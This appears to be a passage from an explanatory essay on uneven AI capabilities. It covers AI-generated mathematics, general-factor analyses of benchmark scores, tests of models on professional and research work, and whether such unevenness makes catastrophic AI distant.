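OpenAI published that release on 6 October 2026. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The release therefore covers about 9% of the problems the model was given. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) adds that OpenAI claims full solutions to only 63% of the 372 problems, and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

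About 42% of the main results, or roughly 156, came with a complete Lean proof. Such a proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the formal statement's definitions, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had done this for the whole collection as of 10 October.

The best-checked major result is the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. The new result is that none has a real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function. Others have repeated the Lean check.

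The other 216 or so results are much less certain. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. It revised fourteen more. A claimed answer to a famous question about equations with fractional solutions depends on two other unconfirmed results from the same release. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, and only one of those seven had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

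Checking had made limited progress by late November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported that about 42% of the results had Lean proofs. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day later. If every relevant zero has a real part of 1/2, none can have one above 7/8, so OpenAI's weaker quasi-Riemann result must also be true.

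### What recombination can explain

Retrieval could plausibly explain these results too. A model may have stored thousands of known techniques, and it could try them in many combinations and keep whatever passes an automatic check. If each try has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, 3,000 independent tries have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

Several mathematicians' descriptions of the proofs fit at least part of this reply. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques are used in the quasi-Riemann proof, called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The computer scientist Henry Yuen, who had left a question open in a 2016 paper, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that OpenAI's proof starts where his paper stopped and gets further with tricks that specialists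 in other fields probably know.

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis may go beyond recombination, but it is 17 million lines long and mathematicians have not yet worked out how much of it is new. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao said in March that such a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. However, Levent Alpöge writes in a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that he guided the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him, and that the argument descends from an older one by Stepanov.

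Astra's results on the Erdős problems do not fit the idea that it searches by luck alone. It solved two of the conjectures in all ten attempts and three others in 4 attempts out of 10, but failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 more. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's first assessment, its proofs for each of the two it always solved used three distinct arguments, so it was not repeating one stored solution. A defender of the luck explanation could answer that some problems have more workable combinations than others, and that each attempt includes hours of searching.

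The number of possible combinations is a bigger problem for this reply. If a model knows 1,000 techniques and a proof needs ten of them in the right order, there are $1{,}000^{10}$, or $10^{30}$, possible sequences. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result in OpenAI's release took between 1 million and 20 million tokens. Even at one sequence per token, the model could have tried only a tiny fraction of them.

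If the model were told after each step whether that step was useful, it would need at most 10,000 tries, 1,000 for each of the 10 steps. But Lean only checks whether a step is valid. The model must therefore have learned to judge which techniques are promising. This is a procedure that works on problems it has never seen, which is most of the general-reasoning account.

Experiments could still show how much the model depends on techniques it already knows. Researchers could train a model only on mathematics from before a technique was discovered, then give it a problem that the technique later solved. A model that can develop new methods might rediscover the technique, while one that only recombines known methods would have to solve the problem another way. Researchers could also invent a small branch of mathematics, explain its rules in the prompt and ask for proofs that familiar methods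 can't provide.

A finished proof can't by itself show how much a model relies on memorization. Human mathematicians also combine known ideas, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even famous problems may be solved by a small change to existing methods. At this level, it is more useful to ask whether a model's procedures work only in mathematics or much more widely. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding.

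### How a general factor is calculated

If the same procedures help with many kinds of tasks, scores on different tests should rise and fall together. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, a single statistical variable that accounts for much of the variation in scores on many different tests.

One common method, principal component analysis, starts with a table of models and tests. Researchers first convert the scores to z-scores, this time relative to the average model instead of the average person. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of tests and put the results in a matrix $R$. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models. Its weights $w$ satisfy

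$$Rw = \lambda_1 w$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest number for which the equation has a solution. With $k$ tests, the component explains a share $\lambda_1 / k$ of the variance. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation $r$, that share is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

If ten tests all correlated at 0.8, a single factor would explain 82% of the variance in their scores. For the 22 areas in *ReLE*, where the average correlation was 0.26, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 29%. The strength of a general factor therefore depends heavily on which models and tests researchers include.

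The first large studies of language models covered an earlier generation of models. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed roughly a hundred models' scores on standard benchmarks. The first principal component explained about 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together about 97%.

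These results conflict less than they seem to. Principal component analysis puts as much shared variation as possible into the first component, while factor analysis usually divides it among several factors that are easier to interpret. Three distinct factors can still be strongly correlated.

In 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a similar structure in newer models. His article *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one main dimension along which scores on all the benchmarks rise together. A second dimension distinguishes models that are good at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

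### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It needs a statistical model to do this because no AI model has taken every test, and old tests become too easy. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three from the available scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

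In an invented example, a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and an $\alpha_b$ of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, and one with 150 should score 73%. If the second model actually scores 98%, the extra 25 points are a spike that its index value doesn't show.

The formula gives each model only one capability value, so the index has a general dimension built in and can't be evidence for one. It is a good summary if most scores lie close to their predicted values. Scores far from their predictions may reflect uneven abilities, but they can also come from how a test is run, as with the two harnesses ARC Prize used for Astra.

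### Correlation without a shared ability

Scores can also rise together when no model has a general ability. In an invented example, mathematics, coding and chart reading depend on three completely separate parts of each model. Developers improve all three parts between 2024 and 2026 by adding more training data for each.

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Coding | Chart reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
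| A | 2024 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2024 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2026 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| D | 2026 | 70 | 80 | 80 |

The three correlations are 0.92, 0.96 and 0.96, and the first component explains 97% of the variance. Almost all of the variation comes from the two-year gap between the older and newer models. An analyst who saw only the scores might mistake this pattern for evidence that the models share one powerful ability.

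The pattern disappears within each year. The model with the higher mathematics score has the lower coding score, and chart reading is unrelated to either. If we subtract each year's average, the correlation between mathematics and coding is −1, and the other two correlations are 0. The first component still explains two-thirds of the remaining variance, but it now represents a trade-off between mathematics and coding.

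Burnham raised the same question about the real data. Skills may transfer from one area to another, or developers may be working on all the benchmarks at once. The retrieval account can also explain the correlations, since a larger model trained on more text would store more answers and templates in every subject. A general factor is therefore weak evidence for either account.

### Controlling for size and date

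Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family of models, capability rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computing power into capability. Controlling for computing power would therefore remove most of the general factor within a family, leaving the differences between families.

Parameter count seems to matter less consistently. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor across 591 language models and 12 tests. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on it, with diminishing returns. Better data and training methods could account for much of the remaining variation, and these also improve with time.

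A general factor that remained after controlling for size, date and training data would be better evidence for a shared ability. If the factor disappeared, the result would be ambiguous. Greater size might itself make models reason better, and controlling for it would then remove the effect researchers want to measure.

Researchers could avoid this problem by giving identical copies of a model the same amount of extra training, one copy in mathematics, another in coding and a third in ordinary text. If mathematics training improved coding and chart reading more than ordinary text did, the abilities would have to share something. If it improved only mathematics, the correlations between scores across existing models would probably come from developers improving everything at once.

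Even if training in one skill improved another, this would not prove that a single general ability exists. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear in test scores when each test draws on a different but overlapping sample of many small abilities. For example, mathematics and coding might both require keeping track of variables, while coding and chart reading might both require attention to layout. Training in mathematics would then help with coding but do little for chart reading.

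### Large spikes alongside a strong general factor

Even if one factor explains 80% of the variance in scores, a model can do unusually well on particular tests. When scores on each test are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 across models, the remaining 20% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. Over 50 tests, a model of average general ability would typically have one score about one standard deviation above average, enough to put it in the top sixth of models on that test.

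A general factor can coexist with the much larger spikes in comparisons with people because it describes differences between models. Its calculation begins by subtracting the models' average score on each test. If every model is far above people in mathematics and below them in chart reading, that subtraction removes the gap.

Suppose adults average 10 in mathematics, with a standard deviation of 10, and 90 in chart reading, with a standard deviation of 5. Model D is then six standard deviations above the adult average in mathematics and two below it in chart reading. With scores limited to 3, its jaggedness index $J$ over these two tests is 2.5. This is close to the maximum, even though one factor explains 97% of the variance between the four invented models.

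## Uneven results in professional work

No program can judge a marketing plan or an architect's drawings as reliably as a computer can check a proof, so researchers who test models on such work mostly rely on human judges. The results depend heavily on the test. In October 2025, the best model in one test matched or beat experienced professionals on nearly half the tasks, while the best AI agent in another completed 2.5% of freelance projects to an acceptable standard.

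### The consultants' experiment

The experiment that introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, so its results describe an old model. The journal version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), reports on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned 385 of them to develop a new product and 373 to solve a business case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI. Within each group, the researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting.

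The product work consisted of 18 tasks about a shoe for a neglected market, from listing ideas and dividing customers into segments to drafting a press release. Three people graded each answer. In the business case, consultants had to recommend the brand with the most growth potential. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but details in the interview notes that came with it changed the answer.

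| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: average quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand: coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

GPT-4 helped with nearly all the shoe tasks, and the consultants who had done worse on the first task benefited most. On the brand case, it made people faster but also more likely to be wrong. The training seems to have made errors even more likely, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups was significant only at the 10% level.

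The researchers had adjusted the tasks in pretests until GPT-4 did the shoe task well and the brand case badly. Their results therefore show what can happen on either side of the frontier, but not how much of a consultant's work lies on each side. The brand case was also the only task they used from beyond the frontier.

The last row of the table shows that graders who did not know the right answer found the arguments written with GPT-4 more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendation was wrong. The shoe tasks had no right answer, so the researchers could score them only by this kind of judgment. If they had scored the brand case the same way, GPT-4 would have seemed to help there too.

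### Two tests of finished work

The consultants' experiment measured how much a model helped people. Later tests compare the model's own work with a professional's.

GDPval is a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A typical task is to produce a spreadsheet, report or slide deck, which takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with a professional's. Neither was labeled, but the style sometimes revealed which was the model's, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

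The experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the best result of the seven models. Results varied widely between sectors and between occupations. The strongest models came close to parity with professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model did badly in some other sectors. Claude produced the best slides, spreadsheets and PDFs, and GPT-5 the best plain text. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the scores of OpenAI's models had been rising roughly in a straight line, so newer models probably do better.

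*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects, in fields including architecture, product design, video games and data analysis. An agent is a model that can use software tools and work through many steps by itself. The researchers got most of the projects by buying past work from freelancers. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and evaluators count a success only if the result fulfils the brief as well as the freelancer's version did and a reasonable client would accept it.

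At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). An update in July 2026 reported much higher rates. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Import AI (2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, give 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project. Some of the improvement may come from the software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety had also strengthened. The gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is about five projects and could be due to chance.

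### Why one score is so much higher

The fairest comparison is between the two results from October 2025, 47.6% and 2.5%. In both tests, the model had to do at least as well as a paid professional, so a stricter definition of success can't explain most of the gap.

The type of work probably explains some of the difference. Mazeika and colleagues note that earlier tests concentrated on software, research and writing, where models were already relatively good. Many of their own projects, such as animations and three-dimensional designs, require a model to judge how something looks or sounds.

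Length could explain even more. The average freelance project takes about four times as long as the average GDPval task. Suppose a project consisted of four such tasks, and a model had an independent 47.6% chance of succeeding at each. If all four had to succeed, the model would complete the project only about 5% of the time ($0.476^4 \approx 0.05$). Real projects don't divide so neatly, but the calculation shows that a model could look nearly expert on single tasks and still fail almost every project.

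Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* shows a similar difference between partial and complete success on long professional tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon led with an average score of 77.4% but passed only 45.9% of the 122 tasks. If a pass earns full marks, the model averaged about 58% on the tasks it failed. A judge's taste is unlikely to explain these failures, because the tasks have checkable outcomes.

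GDPval also supports the idea that task length matters, because models won most often on tasks of up to two hours and less often as tasks got longer. But long tasks may differ from short ones in other ways. An older comparison on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, avoids this by varying the time limit on the same problems. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from Stanford's AI Index for 2025, so they don't describe current models. They do show that whether agents or people do better on the same problems can depend on how long both have to work.

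### Task horizons across domains

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures task length more directly. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to Margondai and colleagues, this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, mainly on software and research engineering tasks, and growth may have sped up in 2024. In 2025, METR compared nine benchmark domains and found broadly similar doubling rates in each.

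Similar rates of growth do not make abilities more even. In an invented example, a model has a horizon of 4 hours in programming and 15 minutes in video editing, and both horizons double every seven months. The programming horizon is 16 times as long, which puts it four doublings, or 28 months, ahead. After 28 months, the horizons are 64 hours and 4 hours. Video editing has reached programming's starting level but is still 28 months behind, and the gap has grown from less than 4 hours to 60.

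The horizon also describes a level of reliability that few employers would accept. Margondai and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's analysis of METR's data, in which the horizon for 80% success is only about a quarter as long. A model with a four-hour horizon would therefore complete 80% of tasks that take about one hour.

### Research questions without published answers

Professional tasks often resemble work that other people have already published. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions whose answers were not public. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when data in tables have changed in ways that make a model's predictions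 unreliable.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Humans had to repair only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran the agents. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

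The agents' early hypotheses were much like the ones the authors had started with, but the agents discarded them after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then stopped looking and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper on that question, called this "a huge leap".

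The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they did not change course. They resembled the models that noticed a trap in a question and went along with the plan anyway. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

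In a second test, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software repeated most of these failures on the question about tables. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly. It did find a real dataset with the kind of change it was supposed to detect, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial changes.

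Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers and might have preferred them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, so it is unclear how well a capable newcomer would have done. The agents also had to hand in a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. But many of the faults did not depend on the reviewers' preferences. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, although the agents had instructions about length.

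### Five explanations of a weak score

A model can do badly at professional work because the content is unfamiliar, the task is long, information is missing, its tools are poor, or the judges dislike the result. Only unfamiliar content bears directly on whether the model reasons or retrieves answers.

| Possible cause | Closest thing to a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar content | None of these studies changes it alone | Unknown |
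| Task length | RE-Bench, with the same problems and different time limits | Agents led after 2 hours, people after 32 |
| Missing context | GDPval, with instructions cut to 42% of their length | GPT-5 did worse |
| Poor tools or prompts | GDPval, with a prompt requiring visual checks | GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 points |
| Grading by taste | Brand case, scored for both correctness and coherence | GPT-4 lowered correctness and raised coherence |

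The results on length and context leave the retrieval and general-reasoning accounts about equally likely. A model that strings together stored templates and one that reasons imperfectly at each step would both make more mistakes over a longer task. Both would also fail if they lacked necessary information, as in Toner's example of the grants manager.

When a prompt told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and look at them before submitting, the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The prompt contained nothing about law or accounting, so some of GPT-5's earlier losses had little to do with stored knowledge or reasoning about the subject.

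Graders' taste can raise or lower a score. On GDPval, pairs of human graders agreed only 71% of the time. When other experts re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losing work, about 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed more than 94% of the time, but agreement is easier when almost every project fails.

The agents succeeded at engineering and failed at research, as both the retrieval account and the general-reasoning account predict. The lack of published answers to recall doesn't by itself explain the difference, because the engineering also served questions that nobody had answered in public. A defender of retrieval can point to the web's many templates for running machine-learning experiments and its few for deciding when to abandon an idea. A defender of general reasoning can argue, following Karpathy, that models get more practice at engineering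 because a program can check it.

The successes are more informative about verbatim recall. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private, and none of the project descriptions can be found by searching the web. Fable 5 completed about 38 projects, and it is very unlikely to have memorized that many finished products. It could still have used templates, because most logos and floor plans resemble earlier ones. GDPval offers less protection against verbatim recall by models trained since its release, because OpenAI published the prompts and files for the 220 tasks behind the main results.

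To test familiarity separately, researchers could write two versions of an accounting task, one using real tax rules and the other using invented ones. Both versions would explain their rules equally fully in the accompanying files and have the same length, tools and graders. Accountants would attempt both to show how much harder the invented rules are for people. If the model's score fell much more than theirs on the invented version, that would be evidence of retrieval.

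### The same average in two different jobs

An employer deciding whether a model can replace a worker needs to know more than its average score. Patwardhan and colleagues provide a formula for the time a task takes when an expert tries the model first, reviews the result, and does the work from scratch if it isn't good enough:

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

Here $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ is the review time, $w$ is the model's win rate and $H$ is the time the expert would need alone. On the 220 tasks, $H$ averaged 404 minutes and $R$ averaged 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the expert, so $M$ was about 4.5 minutes, and $w$ was 39%. The formula gives an average of 360 minutes per task, 11% less than the expert would need alone.

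Suppose this 39% came from two jobs with equally many tasks, and GPT-5 succeeds on 75% of them in one job and 3% in the other. These two success rates are invented, but the times are the measured averages.

| | Success rate | Minutes per task with GPT-5 | Minutes per task without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 75% | 215 | 404 |
| Second job | 3% | 505 | 404 |
| Average | 39% | 360 | 404 |

In the first job, five or six people could do the work of ten. In the second, using GPT-5 on every task would mean hiring two or three more people, because experts would spend nearly two hours reviewing each failure before doing the work themselves. The model saves time only if its success rate is above 28%, the rate at which the time saved by its successes equals the time spent generating and reviewing all its output. An employer who knew only the average might cut one person from each team of ten,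 although the first team could do without four or five people and the second needs all ten.

Even in the first job, the saving depends on reviewers who can recognize the bad quarter of the work. That may be difficult, because in the brand case GPT-4 made wrong recommendations more persuasive. Most of GPT-5's losing work on GDPval was usable or better, but experts rated about 3% of that losing work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. At a win rate of 39%, that is about one in 55 of all tasks. The formula leaves out the cost of such mistakes, and in medicine or finance one mistake could cost more than the model saves.

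## Whether uneven ability makes dangerous AI distant

A model that fails most freelance projects may seem a long way from being able to cause a catastrophe. Some researchers have argued, starting from something like the retrieval account, that language models are not the kind of system that could cause one. With every step written out, the argument is:

1. Uneven ability shows that a model's successes come from stored material.
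2. A model that depends on stored material can't do what the material doesn't cover.
3. Catastrophic acts require something the material doesn't cover.
4. So dangerous AI is distant.

### Who makes the argument

Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, comes closest to defending the whole argument. He attributes both the strengths and the weaknesses of language models to memory, fluency and in-context learning (picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt). Because models need clear instructions for all but the most obvious tasks, he concludes that they lack autonomy and pose no existential threat. He wants governments to concentrate on existing problems such as fake news.

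The research behind his article dates from August 2024, before the first reasoning models. The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) announced the results and predicted that larger models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". Models have since proved open conjectures, so that forecast looks wrong, at least in mathematics. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, drew the narrower conclusion that evidence did not support one supposed source of danger, the spontaneous emergence of complex thinking. She said the results did not mean "that AI is not a threat at all".

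Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and founded AMI Labs, makes a similar argument about current models. In February 2026 he said that language models, "except for a few domains, are mostly information retrieval systems", as Panda (2026) reported in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. In a September talk in Paris, he described their abilities as very limited and rejected existential-risk scenarios, according to Alliancy's *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). In Seoul in October, he named mathematics and software development as the exceptions and said that today's AI was not smart enough to control humanity, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

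Chollet has defended the first two premises without drawing the conclusion. In a post that Willison (2024) reproduces, he wrote that memorization works "as long as you don't need to adapt to novelty". JWS, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, did connect Chollet's view to danger. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a commentary on Chollet's 2024 interview with Patel, argues that if Chollet is right, research on AI safety is probably not overwhelmingly valuable. JWS thought that models that rely on memorization were more likely to cause economic disruption than catastrophe, and that nobody could prepare well for a general AI system whose design was still unknown.

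### Testing the premises

The first premise is doubtful. A model that reasons would also fail some easy tasks, and the evidence from altered puzzles and new proofs fits a mixture of retrieval and reasoning better than retrieval alone. In June 2026 LeCun told an audience that AI was not yet a way of generating new knowledge, according to Xataka's *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*. By October he was making an exception for mathematics and software. Cyberattacks consist largely of software, so LeCun himself thinks models do more than replay what they have read in one of the fields that people worry about most.

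Evidence from failures on easy tasks also goes out of date quickly. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* cites leading models' low scores on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 as a reason to expect no artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks) this decade. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since made that evidence look dated.

The second premise is true of verbatim recall almost by definition. It is less clearly true of stored templates, because a model can combine them. According to *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, Chollet thinks language models can't adapt to novelty unless they keep learning while they work or run inside a program that searches through possible answers. An agent that tries proofs and checks them in Lean is close to the second exception.

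Chollet also told Patel that memorization could automate many jobs, potentially most of today's, if the tasks stayed the same. He thinks memorization falls short of intelligence because the world keeps changing. If he is right, the argument for distant danger depends on whether catastrophic acts require anything new.

This third premise is the weakest. People have done enormous harm with methods that were already well known, and a model can make a known method much cheaper. Suppose a fraudulent message deceives one reader in 10,000. If a person who could earn $12 an hour elsewhere spends five minutes writing each message, a message costs $1 and deceiving one victim costs $10,000, more than most victims would lose. If a model writes each message for a tenth of a cent, deceiving one victim costs $10, and the same method becomes profitable.

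Tayyar Madabushi accepts much of this. He writes that bad actors can produce fake news in perfect English at almost no cost, and that the threat to democracies "cannot be overstated". He concludes only that models do not threaten humanity's existence. The psychologist Gary Marcus similarly called existential threats "overblown" but urged caution about the rapid development and adoption of AI, according to The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023).

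The third premise is more plausible if it covers only extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Known attacks often have known defences, and defenders change their behaviour once an attack begins, so an attacker would probably have to adapt. Some of the necessary skill may also not be written down anywhere, such as the hands-on laboratory experience Toner described, which making a dangerous substance would take. But if an attacker already has the practical skill and lacks only published knowledge, retrieval is the ability that would help.

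### What "distant" means

Even if all three premises were true of today's language models, they would not show how far away dangerous AI is, because someone could build a different kind of system. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also expects language models to plateau, made this point in reply to JWS. He imagined a world that expects hostile or friendly aliens to arrive at an unknown date. A scientist mistakes meteors for their ships. When others discover the error, people lose their estimate of when the aliens will arrive, but the aliens are no less likely to come. JWS answered that there was never good evidence for the aliens.

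Byrnes also pointed out that Chollet expected AGI between about 2038 and 2048. That is 12 to 22 years from 2026, which not everyone would call distant.

LeCun's own work raises the same difficulty. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he told a Seoul audience that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. AMI Labs is developing systems intended to do both. If it succeeds, a reassurance based on the limits of language models won't apply to its products. LeCun separately argues that AI development with proper safety standards is less risky than building jet aircraft. That engineering claim would have to hold for capable systems as well as limited ones.

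Forecasters disagree on how soon better systems will come. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists anything from a plateau to dramatic acceleration as plausible by 2030. Distance from AGI may also be the wrong thing to measure. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), dangerous abilities may come before AGI, however AGI is defined, which is why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety rules that apply when a model acquires specific abilities.

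### Three structures of harm

Whether a weakness in a model offers any protection depends on what a harmful act requires and who is helping.

Sometimes a single spike is enough to make a model dangerous. A spike is an ability far above the model's floor, which is the level it reaches across all tasks. A model that writes fluently can mass-produce propaganda even if it can't read a clock. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a narrow ability can have serious consequences when it operates through a powerful interface or influences a critical decision. An arithmetic error that is trivial in a homework answer may be very costly in a system that approves payments.

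The history of chess programs shows that AI can become very good at one task without being good at others. When the only known chess players were people, it was natural to think that playing well required general intelligence. *The AI Progress Paradox* notes that programmers then wrote programs that played well using methods that had very little to do with general intelligence, and suggests that the achievements of language models may be similar. This is a good reason not to infer general ability from one impressive result, and also a reason to think that a dangerous ability could appear without general ability.

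A model whose weakest abilities are very poor would probably have little effect on society, even if it excelled at some tasks. Morris and colleagues suspect this because most consequential tasks need at least some memory or planning.

Other harms require several abilities together. Morris and colleagues give planning a biological attack and navigating a cyber-exploit as examples, because these acts usually combine reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field. The weakest of the required abilities limits what a model can do, so being good at the others may not help much. A high score on a reasoning test does not show that a model can plan, use tools or carry anything out.

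In the remaining cases, people supply what the model lacks. Toner calls combinations of people and AI "centaurs" and expects them to matter for a long time, because people can fill in where AI is weak. She was talking mostly about ordinary work and decision-making, but a criminal group can do the same. The relevant measure is then uplift, which is how much more people can accomplish with a model than without it.

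An act can move from one of these structures to another. If an attack requires five abilities, a model that has four of them cannot carry it out alone, but it could with the help of a person who has the fifth.

### Multiplying abilities

If an act requires $n$ abilities, and the model succeeds at the part needing ability $i$ with probability $p_i$, the chance that everything succeeds is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

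An invented model has a 0.95 chance of success with each of four abilities and a 0.20 chance with a fifth. Its chance of succeeding with all five is $0.95^4 \times 0.20$, or about 0.16. Making the four strong abilities perfect would raise this only to 0.20. Improving the fifth to 0.90 instead would raise it to $0.95^4 \times 0.90$, or about 0.73. The overall chance would more than quadruple, while the average of the five would rise from 0.80 to 0.94, an increase that would look unremarkable in a table of test scores.

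Developers might need years to make that improvement. A person who already has a 0.90 chance of success at the fifth part can make the same difference immediately, with no change to the model. Suppose this person has only a 0.30 chance at each of the other four parts. Working alone, the person succeeds less than 1% of the time ($0.30^4 \times 0.90 \approx 0.007$), and the model alone succeeds 16% of the time. Together they succeed 73% of the time. Assessing either the model or the person alone would miss most of the danger.

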